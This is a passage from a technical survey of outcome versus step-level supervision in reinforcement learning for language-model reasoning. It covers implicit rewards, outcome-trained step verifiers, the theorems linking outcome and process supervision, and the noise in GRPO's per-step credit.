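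Zhang and colleagues had found that scorers trained on sampled continuations show the same split between picking answers and finding mistakes. They traced it to labels that conflate whether a step is valid with whether later steps succeed. Implicit rewards have the same problem because they also approximate a value. In the earlier multiplication that began with 36 × 20 = 740, suppose an implicit scorer is perfectly fitted, with β = 1 and the same small model as the reference. It would give +0.89 to the false line 36 × 5 = 160, which cancels the error, and −0.07 to the true line 36 × 5 = 180.

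This can't be the whole explanation, because SCAN also learns from sampled continuations and scored much higher than the implicit method. Gao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total score of a complete response, but checking steps requires a score for each one. A two-step response can reach a total of 2 as 2 + 0, 0 + 2 or 5 − 3, and the outcome label is the same in all three cases. The model might assign the score to formatting or to stock phrases that tend to appear in correct responses.

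This is consistent with Yuan's identity, in which the partial sums have a definite meaning. Knowing r(y) for every possible response would determine all the partial sums, but training uses only a few responses per problem, and these barely constrain how the reward is divided between steps.

#### Training every prefix

Gao and colleagues address this by keeping the log-ratio but training it to predict the outcome at every *prefix*, meaning the response up to any given token. They average the log-ratio over the tokens in each prefix, then train this average to be above a positive margin at every prefix of a correct response and below the negative of that margin at every prefix of a wrong response.

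The method labels the beginning of a response by how the response ended, and these labels average out across responses. In the example of 100 rollouts, the flawed first step leads to 12 correct responses and 28 wrong ones. Without the margin, the best prediction for that prefix is 12/40 = 0.30, which is its step value. The method replaces a soft value that training barely constrains with an ordinary value that training targets. In practice, the scores aren't calibrated probabilities because the method uses the margin and balanced training data.

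The results on ProcessBench improved for all four starting models. Q-RM, in the last column, is an explicitly trained token scorer.

| Starting model | Yuan's method | Prefix training | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

Some of the original method's weakness may come from unfamiliar text, since the ProcessBench solutions lack the explicit tags for actions such as "assess" and "verify" that the training solutions had. The gain also shrank to 3.4 points on the largest model. In best-of-N selection, where the candidates had the training format, prefix training gained three points on the smallest model and almost nothing on the largest.

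Which prefixes are best to emphasize again depends on the task. On the smallest model, giving more weight to early prefixes raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes lowered the ProcessBench score to 37.2 and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5%.

Adding the repaired scores to GRPO also raised average accuracy, from 14.5% to 16.3% on the smallest Qwen model and from 33.5% to 36.3% on the largest, with smaller gains on the Llama models. However, the scores still measure usefulness rather than correctness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix containing an error counts as correct whenever the response later recovers. The scores are also unreliable for single tokens. Across 2,500 possible next tokens, the change in score had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether one sampled continuation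 succeeded. A low correlation was to be expected because one continuation is a very noisy measure, but the result gives no support for treating these changes as precise step advantages.

### A verifier that learns to check steps

Outcome labels can still teach a model to find errors, despite the low scores for implicit rewards. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues obtained much better results by having the model write out its checks. Their method, TIPS, trains a verifier that reads a problem and a solution it didn't write. The verifier reasons about the solution in words, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction about the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to everything the verifier wrote, including the step labels, which no one checks.

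Training on only 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of the Qwen3-4B model in the table above from 63.8 to 77.7. The "thinking" version, which writes longer reasoning, went from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 when simply asked to check the steps. Training added just 0.7 points for a version of the verifier that had to give its labels without reasoning first.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps. Let Z be the verifier's reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and M the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. If the verifier predicts the outcome wrongly with probability e, then

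I(Z; Y | M) ≥ H(D | M) − h(e) − H(D | Y, M).

The left side is the information about the step labels that Z adds to M. On the right, H(D | M) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, and H(D | Y, M) is the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known.

The proof has two parts. First, a verifier that is usually right must have resolved most of its initial uncertainty about the outcome D, so its reasoning Z carries at least H(D | M) − h(e) bits about D, where e is the error rate. Second, if the step labels nearly determine the outcome, most of this information is also about the step labels. For example, if the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 10%, and 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain once the step labels are known, the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33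 bits about the step labels.

That guarantee is weak because a verifier could meet it by ignoring the steps, solving the problem itself and comparing answers. A wrong answer means that some step is probably flawed, which counts as information about Y, but it doesn't show which step. The bound also applies to the reasoning Z, not to the step labels that the verifier writes afterwards.

The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence than the theorem does that the verifier learned to locate errors. To test whether the verifier had just become better at mathematics, Fan and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B model to solve problems, using ordinary final-answer rewards. It became better than the TIPS model at solving competition problems, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Two human experts also reviewed 60 of the verifier's assessments and found that it had correctly identified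 the first error in 47 and accurately explained it in 38 of those.

The contrast between the two training runs fits the view that outcome rewards strengthen whatever helps to earn them. Checking whether steps are valid helps a verifier predict the outcome, so its reward favors judging steps correctly. A solver is rewarded for reaching the correct answer, and in this experiment learning to do that didn't make the model better at recognizing invalid steps.

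Fan and colleagues give four conditions under which the verifier's improvement should weaken:

- The model can guess the outcome before reasoning, perhaps from superficial features of the solution. H(D | M) is then small, and the reasoning needn't contain anything about the steps.
- Training fails to make the outcome predictions accurate, so h(e) stays large.
- The step labels don't settle the outcome. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if every action it took was reasonable. In agent tasks the share of first errors that the verifiers located rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.
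- The starting model is too weak to put useful checks into words.

A run with the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct illustrates the last condition. The model's outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had learned to recognize wrong solutions without finding where they went wrong. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks. Since the reward can't distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and the verifier's responses start getting shorter.

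## What the theorems equating outcome and step supervision prove

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a standard condition on the data, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. They suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Their result appears to conflict with the conclusion one might draw from Fan and colleagues' verifiers, that step labels are necessary, because outcome labels taught some of those verifiers to locate errors but others only to recognize wrong answers.

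In this theorem, however, step rewards are numbers that add up to the outcome. They don't have to indicate whether a step is valid.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a rollout. Each step has a true reward that depends only on the current state and the step taken, and these rewards add up to the rollout's total reward R, which is between 0 and 1. The learner receives every step reward under process supervision but only R under outcome supervision. Learning is *offline*, meaning it uses a fixed set of n rollouts from an existing policy, whereas GRPO samples new ones every round.

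Jia and colleagues convert outcome data into step data as follows:

1. Split the rollouts into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the step-reward function whose sums best match the observed totals, by least squares, from a given set of M candidates that includes the true one.
3. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

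With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the algorithm's own error plus a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where C measures coverage, or how well the data includes the situations that other policies would visit. The number of rollouts needed for an error of ε therefore grows as H³C/ε². Polynomial growth can still be expensive. With 20 steps, C = 2, a million candidate functions, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 27 million rollouts before the unspecified constant.

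### Why coverage of single steps is enough

There are two ways to measure coverage. *Trajectory coverage* is the largest ratio between a whole rollout's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the data. *State-action coverage* is the largest such ratio for a state and the step taken there, with each pair's probability summed over all the rollouts that pass through it. Larger ratios mean worse coverage.

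Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. The data policy chooses at random, while the new policy always takes the first option. At each step, the new policy takes the first option twice as often as the data policy, so the state-action ratio is 2. It produces the rollout of all first options 2²⁰ times as often, so the trajectory ratio is about a million.

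The theorem is surprising because the smaller ratio suffices. Least squares controls only the error in the total, and errors in separate steps can cancel. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The proof rules this out by using states that many rollouts share. Suppose two routes lead into a state, two continuations lead out of it, and the data contains all four combinations. If the fitted totals are exactly right, each route's error must cancel each continuation's error, so both routes have the same error, say +0.3, and both continuations have −0.3. A new policy can change how often it uses each route, but the errors still cancel. With an imperfect fit, states where the errors fail to cancel must be rare in the data, and they are at most C times as common under the new policy.

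This example also shows that the theorem guarantees less about steps than its terminology suggests. The method predicts the value of whole policies correctly, but its fitted rewards are wrong by 0.3 on either side of the shared state, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

For language models, the benefit of shared states mostly disappears. The state is all the text so far, so two different derivations never arrive at the same state, and the last state contains the whole rollout. In their discussion of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage in this setting. The equivalence with step supervision still holds because the same ratio limits both guarantees, but both may be exponentially weak.

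*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats differently worded steps with the same content as a single state, but still places long reasoning outside the theorem's useful range because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

A good starting model can avoid much of this problem. If it gets each of 20 required steps right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36% of rollouts. A policy that produced only those successful rollouts, in the same proportions, would make each one just 2.8 times as likely. Trajectory coverage is therefore poor mainly when the model rarely succeeds.

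### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues' other main result concerns a learner that can sample completions from any point in a rollout. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as an optimal step reward, meaning that maximizing its sum over a rollout leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome.

The reason is the cancellation in line (4) of the earlier derivation, which leaves R − V(s₀) whichever policy generated the rollout. Subtracting the same V(s₀) from every rollout on a problem doesn't change which policy is best. Action values, written Q, don't cancel this way, so summing them counts the same prospect of success again at every step.

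Jia and colleagues give a two-step example, which we can read as a model choosing between two methods and then executing one. Method B always succeeds if executed well and always fails if executed badly. Method C succeeds two thirds of the time if executed well and half the time if executed badly. The policy that supplies the scores always picks B and would execute either method badly.

| Method and execution | True success rate | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
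|---|---|---|---|
| B, well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Training on Q leads to method C, which loses a third of the achievable success rate, while training on the advantages leads to method B. This is a serious objection to adding up raw success estimates as step rewards, a common way to imitate process supervision.

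However, "optimal" applies only to the sum. At the first step, C has an advantage of 1/2 and B has 0, so someone who judged that step by its own score would still choose C, the worse method. This happens because the scores reflect what the weak policy would do next.

An optimal step reward also does not give sound reasoning more total credit. The advantages in the rollout that reached 900 through two errors have the same sum as those in a correct rollout with no errors.

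### The price of seeing only the total

GRPO trains models on data they generate themselves, so results for online learning are closer to practice. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces coverage with *coverability*, the worst coverage ratio under the best possible data distribution. When coverability is bounded, the number of rollouts its algorithm needs grows as H³/ε², only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm that uses step rewards.

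The algorithm has to estimate step rewards and values together, because estimating the rewards first can leave it stuck on a worse choice. In one of the paper's examples, the first step is worth 0.20 and the second offers a choice between 0.20 and 0.19. An alternative estimate assigns 0 to the first step and 0.38 and 0.39 to the two options. Both sets of rewards give a total of 0.39 for the second option, so a learner that has tried only that option may settle on the alternative estimate, rank the second option highest, and never try the better one.

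Chen and colleagues also construct a class of problems for which outcome data is exponentially worse. The learner chooses a direction from a large set and tries to match a hidden one. Let x measure how similar the two are, with x = 1 for a match and x at most 2/3 otherwise. The two steps then earn

first step: (1 + x + b)/3

second step: (1 − x)/3,

where b is a bonus of 1/3 for a match and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees both rewards learns x each time, and so knows whether a guess was close. In the total, x cancels. Every wrong choice earns 0.667 and the right one earns 0.778, so the learner has to search blindly. In 100 dimensions their construction allows about 640 million choices. The number of rollouts needed with step rewards grows only as the square of the dimension.

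This is consistent with the near-equivalence. Each of the 640 million choices leads to its own state, so no dataset covers them all well and coverability is enormous. Step rewards make the problem easy because their simple structure lets the learner generalize from a few choices to the rest. Language models also face far more possible steps than they can try and depend on generalization, so favorable bounds based on coverage may not describe them well. But the construction is designed to hide the useful signal, and there is no evidence that ordinary mathematics problems hide it too.

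*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a tighter bound than Jia and colleagues on how many rollouts offline learning needs with outcome supervision. It lets every step earn up to 1, so the total reward can reach H. On this scale, outcome supervision needs about H⁴/ε² rollouts when coverage is good, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for step supervision. Jia and colleagues' bound would be H⁵/ε² on the same scale. The newer bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

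The hard case has one state per step, two options and no randomness in what follows a choice. The additional factor of H therefore comes from compressing H separate rewards into one number. A 20-step solution would need roughly 20 times as many rollouts. That is a substantial increase, but it might still cost less than hiring people to label the steps.

#### A claimed separation that the proof does not establish

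Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that step labels reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of order n/log n, where n is now the number of steps. The value of n/log n is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim concerns training a verifier to recognize whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, not training a policy, so both it and Jia and colleagues' theorem could be true. It assumes "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two models can give the same distribution of final answers while differing in their intermediate steps.

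The thesis's bounds don't support the claimed factor. With T examples, they put the verifier's error at no more than Dn ln(T/n)/T with step labels and no less than Dn ln(T)/T with outcome labels, where D measures the complexity of the models. Both bounds contain the same factor n, and for n = 20 and T = 100,000 they differ by a factor of about 1.35. The longer proof in the appendix doesn't support the claimed factor either, because its lower bound for outcome labels is smaller than its upper bound for step labels, so the two errors could be equal.

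Guo also reports an experiment on MATH, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, in which outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as step supervision to reach the same verifier error. This suggests that step labels can help considerably, but a single ratio can't show how the benefit grows with chain length.

### Step rewards that add up are not validity labels

When a checker gives a reward R for the final answer only, one correct set of step rewards gives R to the last step and zero to every other step. With these step rewards, the equivalence between outcome and process supervision is trivial, because they contain no more information than R.

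Validity labels, by contrast, give each sound step a 1 and each flawed step a 0. A three-step solution that reaches 900 without errors scores 1, 1, 1. The solution that goes through 740 and 160 scores 0, 0, 1, because only its last step is sound. Their outcomes are equal but their sums are 3 and 1, so no single rescaling can make both sums equal the outcome.

Jia and colleagues introduce process supervision partly as a way to catch mistakes in solutions with correct final answers, but their theorem doesn't cover labels that mark such mistakes. It therefore gives no reason to dismiss an advantage found with human judgements of correctness, such as those Lightman and colleagues collected, because those labels may contain information that the outcome doesn't.

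#### Two problems that outcomes cannot tell apart

Suppose a prompt asks for (1 ∘ 2) ∘ 3 without defining the operation ∘. In one version of the problem ∘ means addition, and in the other it means multiplication. The answer is 6 in both, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 1 × 2 × 3. The checker accepts only 6.

| Rollout | Reward in both versions | Steps if ∘ is addition | Steps if ∘ is multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
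| 1 ∘ 2 = 3, then 3 ∘ 3 = 6 | 1 | sound, sound | flawed, flawed |
| 1 ∘ 2 = 2, then 2 ∘ 3 = 6 | 1 | flawed, flawed | sound, sound |
| 1 ∘ 2 = 3, then 3 ∘ 3 = 9 | 0 | sound, flawed | flawed, sound |

Every possible rollout earns the same reward in both versions. The prompt is also the same, so a model produces each rollout with the same probability, and any dataset of rollouts and rewards is equally likely in either version. Any method that uses only this data, however many samples it has, must therefore treat the two versions identically. But for the steps in the table, every label that is right in one version is wrong in the other.

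More varied problems would help here. The expression (2 ∘ 3) ∘ 4 equals 9 under addition and 24 under multiplication, so a model that used the wrong operation would lose reward, but only because the error now changes the answer. Emadi makes the general point that, with outcome supervision, any test of a step's validity has to rely on differences in outcomes. An error that doesn't change any outcome in training therefore doesn't affect the rewards.

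Information from outside the rewards can settle the matter. A pre-trained model has already learned what "+" means, and outcome training may encourage it to use that meaning, but it could not have learned the meaning from the rewards alone.

The information bound of Fan and colleagues has the same difficulty. It holds for any step labels, including both the addition labels and the multiplication labels, so it can't show which set describes validity.

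### What would link outcomes to validity

An additional assumption has to connect the two. Emadi makes the strong assumption that a rollout succeeds only if every step is valid, so R is the product of the validity labels. A single success is then enough to show that every step in that rollout is valid. A failure shows that at least one step is flawed, but not which one.

This is a reasonable model of a formal proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every inference passes. It is false for final-answer checking whenever flawed positives exist. In the ∘ problem, it would imply that both 1 ∘ 2 = 3 and 1 ∘ 2 = 2 are correct.

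Learning can also be much harder when every step must be valid. Ren and Xie prove that when the outcome is 1 only if all H steps succeed, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H rollouts, even with a state-action coverage ratio of at most 2. For example, random settings open a combination lock with 20 two-way switches about once in a million attempts, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about which switches are wrong. If each switch were labeled right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

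This is a worst case. Learning is much easier for the earlier model that gets each step right 95% of the time, because it succeeds in more than a third of its attempts. Still, the additive assumption that makes outcome learning efficient doesn't identify which steps are valid. The all-steps assumption would, but it can make learning exponentially harder.

Adding up validity labels instead doesn't avoid the conflict, because it changes the goal. In an example from Emadi, a model that gets 99% of steps right averages 99 out of 100 on a 100-step chain, but it gets all 100 steps right only about 37% of the time.

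A weaker link would be that sound steps have positive step advantages and flawed steps have negative ones at every point the model reaches. We could then tell from enough outcome data which steps are sound. This link is much stronger than Wen and colleagues' premise, which compares only the average success of sound and flawed chains. The link fails for the difference of squares in 36 × 25, a sound step that was harmful to the small model, and for the false line that cancelled an earlier error.

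Outcome data can't confirm that this link holds. Suppose a model nearly always reaches the correct final answer after writing 1 ∘ 2 = 3 but rarely does after writing 1 ∘ 2 = 2. At this first step, the link holds if ∘ means addition and fails if it means multiplication, but the rewards are the same either way. To find out which it is, someone has to check some of the steps against the definition of ∘.

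## How much step-level credit survives with few samples

With unlimited rollouts, outcome rewards would show how useful each step is, though not whether it is sound. But training uses few rollouts, often eight in a GRPO group. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 per problem over a whole training run. With so few, chance can outweigh a step's true effect, and the credit a step receives in one run may be far from its average.

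### The noise in one step's credit

Suppose the current model solves a problem half the time, and a certain step raises its chance of success to 55%. The step advantage is 0.05. The reward of a single rollout is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is ten times the effect. Averaging over n rollouts that contain the step gives a standard error (the typical gap between the average and the true value) of

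0.5 / √n.

Bringing this down to 0.05 takes (0.5/0.05)² = 100 rollouts. Halving it again takes 400.

| Rollouts through the step | Standard error | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 39% |
| 25 | 0.100 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 2% |

Only rollouts that contain the step help estimate its credit. If the model takes the step in a quarter of its attempts, collecting 100 such rollouts requires about 400 attempts at the problem, and the policy will have changed long before then.

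The table also assumes we know the 50% starting value exactly, but GRPO has to estimate it from the group. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the variance of a baseline computed from the other K − 1 rollouts as p(1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the success rate. At p = 0.5, going from eight rollouts to 16 lowers the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13. In a batch of fixed size, using 16 rollouts also halves the number of problems.

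Wang and colleagues derive the best weight to give a noisy step estimate, which is roughly the share of the variance in returns that comes from the choice of action rather than from what happens afterwards. If advantages at a given step are typically about 0.05 and the total variance is 0.25, that share is 0.05²/0.25, or 1%. A success that beats the baseline by 0.5 is then evidence for a step advantage of only about 0.005. GRPO applies the full 0.5 to every step and relies on other rollouts to cancel the excess.

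In one example, an agent shopping for meat snacks correctly clicked on the same flavour from the same product page in two successful attempts. One attempt took eight steps, and the other, in which the agent went through more search results, took 23. GiGPO discounts later rewards, so it gave the same correct click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. With the adjusted weights, the click received +1.07 and +0.35.

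### Long solutions and common habits

The step advantages along a rollout add up to R − V(s₀) (line (4) of the derivation). Each one averages zero given the text before it, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the reward. On a problem that the model solves half the time, that total is 0.25, however long the solution is.

If 25 steps contribute equally, each has a typical advantage of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, and it takes 25 rollouts to reduce the standard error to that size. With 100 steps, the typical advantage is 0.05, and it takes 100 rollouts. The number of rollouts needed to judge a step therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the same reward also reflects random variation in all the other steps.

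Real solutions aren't this even. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages on a sample of competition mathematics problems and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. In one of their examples, a single step was decisive, and the model always finished correctly after it. Outcome rewards can reveal such steps quickly, since a step with an advantage of 0.4 stands out from the noise after about two rollouts ((0.5/0.4)² ≈ 1.6). The credit for the neutral steps around them is almost pure noise and moves their probabilities up or down at random.

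Similar problems also help, because the model solves them all with the same parameters. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 problems with eight rollouts each, and the model checks its answer by substitution in half of the rollouts. That gives 4,000 examples of checking and a standard error of about 0.008. An average advantage of 0.05 is then easy to detect, so training can reinforce checking even though the rewards don't show whether any single check helped.

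It learns an average across problems this way, so pooling helps little with a step that matters on only one problem, such as choosing the right substitution for a particular integral.

### Credit for shared openings

Rollouts for the same problem sometimes begin with the same tokens, and GRPO then automatically pools their rewards for those tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO's loss in this case equals that of an algorithm which uses step rewards and scores a shared prefix by the mean reward of the rollouts that begin with it. They assume that GRPO divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, as DAPO does, and makes one update per batch.

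This equality holds exactly in every group, not just on average, because the gradient for a shared token is identical in each rollout that contains it. If three such rollouts have advantages a, b and c, they together contribute (a + b + c) times that gradient, the same as if each had the mean advantage.

In Sullivan and Koller's example, six rollouts receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. The mean reward is 0.417 and the sample standard deviation is 0.376. The third rollout, the best in the group, has an advantage of +1.55, and the fourth and fifth have −1.11 each. These three advantages average −0.22, so the update makes the opening of the best rollout less likely, even though it makes the rest of that rollout more likely.

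As the group grows, the mean reward after a prefix approaches the prefix's step value, V(prefix). The prefix's score, before division by the standard deviation, approaches V(prefix) − V(s₀), which is the sum of the step advantages so far. The part of this sum that comes from earlier steps adds nothing to the average gradient, for the reason given in the derivation.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six rollouts contained some shared prefix. This is a weak measure of how much reasoning the rollouts share, since a group counts if just two of them have the same first token. If two 2,000-token rollouts share a stock opening of 20 tokens, 99% of their text gets the same credit as before. Steps with the same content but different wording don't count as shared.

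A better measure is the proportion of tokens inside shared prefixes. It rose sharply during training as validation accuracy levelled off, so the overlap was greatest when the model had the least room to improve. Even where prefixes overlap, a mean over two or three rollouts is very noisy, with a standard error of 0.35 for two or 0.29 for three at a success rate of 50%. The theorem describes how GRPO distributes credit, but regrouping by shared prefix adds no information about the steps.

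#### Whether the negative score is a defect

Sullivan and Koller treat the −0.22 as a flaw, which is worse because three rollouts apply it at once. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share the prefix at that point. This changes the total credit on the opening from −0.66 to −0.22.

For the current model, though, the policy gradient should give the opening a negative score on these samples. Rollouts with the opening earned 0.33 on average, and the others earned 0.5. Three rollouts can't establish that those averages are accurate, but if they are, using the opening less often raises the expected reward. The negative score is a mistake only if the model would soon have learned to continue well from that opening.

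Their synthetic task shows the difference. A small GPT-2 model makes four left-or-right choices. In one version, a single target path earns +1, the seven other paths with the same first move earn −1, and the eight paths with the opposite first move earn +0.7. A model that chooses at random averages −0.75 after the target's first move. That move becomes the better choice only when the model completes the target more than 85% of the time after making it, since at 85% the average reward is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Below that rate, GRPO is right to discourage the move, and the model learns to take the paths that earn +0.7.

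In the last 50 of 250 training steps, GRPO produced the target path 0% of the time and λ-GRPO 75%, averaged over five runs. λ-GRPO also did better in the five other versions. It probably works by slowing changes to the early moves, which many rollouts share, while the model learns the later ones. The underlying problem is the same as in Barzilai and colleagues' two-step task, where training abandons a method that the model can start but not yet finish. The drawback of dividing by the count is that common prefixes are no longer weighted in proportion to their frequency, so the update is no longer the policy gradient.

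On real problems, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in three of four comparisons. Without the drift penalty, the Qwen model averaged 48.4% across five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 55.8% with λ-GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 53.9% and 57.4%. The untrained model averaged 51.8%, so part of the larger gain came from avoiding the drop that GRPO caused. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, switching from GRPO to λ-GRPO raised the average from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty, but the average fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with the penalty. Two of the benchmarks are so small that each Qwen score on them is uncertain by 6 to 9 percentage points.

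### Estimating step values directly

If noise is the main obstacle, better estimates of step values should improve training without any change to the reward. VinePPO tests this by making Monte Carlo estimates from nine completions sampled at the end of every step in a training rollout. A step's credit is the average reward of completions that start after it minus the average for those that start before it. Like GRPO's credit, this equals the step advantage on average.

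The comparison used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than GRPO, PPO and the other baselines with the same number of training rollouts, not counting its extra completions. The extra completions made each iteration up to five times slower than PPO's on the small model and twice as slow on the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps on the small model and 2.8 times fewer on the large one, so it took about a third of the time on the small model and two thirds on the large one.

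Nine completions are too few to measure a small effect well. For a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the difference between two averages of nine has a standard error of about 0.24. The method's advantage probably comes from steps that don't matter. Once the model is certain to succeed, all the completions from before and after a step succeed, so the step gets exactly zero credit, whereas GRPO would keep giving it positive credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that 70–90% of their estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, which fits this explanation because nine samples can be that accurate only if most positions are already close to certain success or failure.

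#### Learned values

An option that needs less compute is the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict success from partial text. PPO's critics are poor at this. When Kazemnejad and colleagues had one pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. In an example from *TPPO*, a response went from a correct statement to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. Sampled completions showed the chance of success falling by 0.992, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over many such stretches of text, the critic got the direction of the change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% late.

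How a critic affects credit depends on a PPO setting called λ (unrelated to λ-GRPO). At λ = 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic is just a baseline and its errors add only noise. At λ = 0, the credit is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, so any error enters the update directly.

Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 and gave the critic information that the policy couldn't see, such as the correct answer or a solved Sudoku grid. This information doesn't depend on which step the model takes next, so the average gradient stays the same. Any gain must therefore come from less noise, which makes this the cleanest test of the question. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned more training reward with the informed critic than with an ordinary critic in all four settings, and more than with GRPO's group mean in the three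 where that comparison was possible.

The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn over as many as 32,768 tokens, and smallest on short puzzles with eight rollouts per problem. That fits the arithmetic for long solutions. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, so a learned baseline can be worse than a simple average. The comparison with GRPO didn't give both methods the same amount of computation, and the critic needs its own processors.

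*TPPO* also uses λ = 1 in its main experiments. Its critic outputs the change in the log-odds of success at each position and adds these changes up, instead of predicting each value separately. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.9%, against 38.5% for GRPO and 37.5% for ordinary PPO, with no additional rollouts. But when both kinds of critic learned from the same fixed policy, TPPO's got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for PPO's. TPPO's credits agreed in sign with sampled ones 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. The benefit probably came more from a better baseline than from identifying which steps had helped.

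Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for token-level credit in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. Their critic reads up to 31 other rollouts for the same problem, with their rewards, before it scores a new one. In the middle third of a solution, where prediction is hardest, its squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a critic without this context. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 new rollouts and tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GRPO raised the score from 9.48% to 18.96%.

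| Critic | AIME 2025, λ = 0.99 | AIME 2025, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other rollouts as context | 16.56% | 29.27% |

The better critic made a large difference when it supplied the credit, but none when it served mainly as a baseline. This suggests that GRPO loses a lot by giving every token the same credit. An imperfect critic at λ = 0 also changes the average update, however, so the result isn't only about noise. GRPO also had less data to draw on, because the critic had already learned from 32 rollouts for each problem in a large offline collection. Fine-tuning the model on the correct rollouts from that collection reached only 13.02%. Manvi and colleagues tested one model with a fixed critic, so it is unclear whether the gain would last through a long run in which the policy keeps changing.

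Finer credit isn't always better by itself. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares credit for whole attempts with credit for single steps on simulated household tasks. Whole-attempt credit gave a success rate of 85.9%, and the noisier step credit gave 84.6%. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%. A mixture that relied more on step credit where the model's response was less predictable reached 96.9%. When the same weights were shuffled among the steps of each attempt, the success rate was only 88.5%.

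### Measuring progress with another model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) add a per-step bonus to the outcome reward. The bonus is the step's advantage under a different model, the *prover*, because the model's own step advantages would not change the direction of the average update. A step earns this bonus if it makes the prover more likely to succeed, even in a rollout that fails.

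The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success from 10% to 20%. For a prover that takes the best of four attempts, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, which makes the step's effect much easier to detect. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the effect is hard to detect because the prover would have succeeded anyway.

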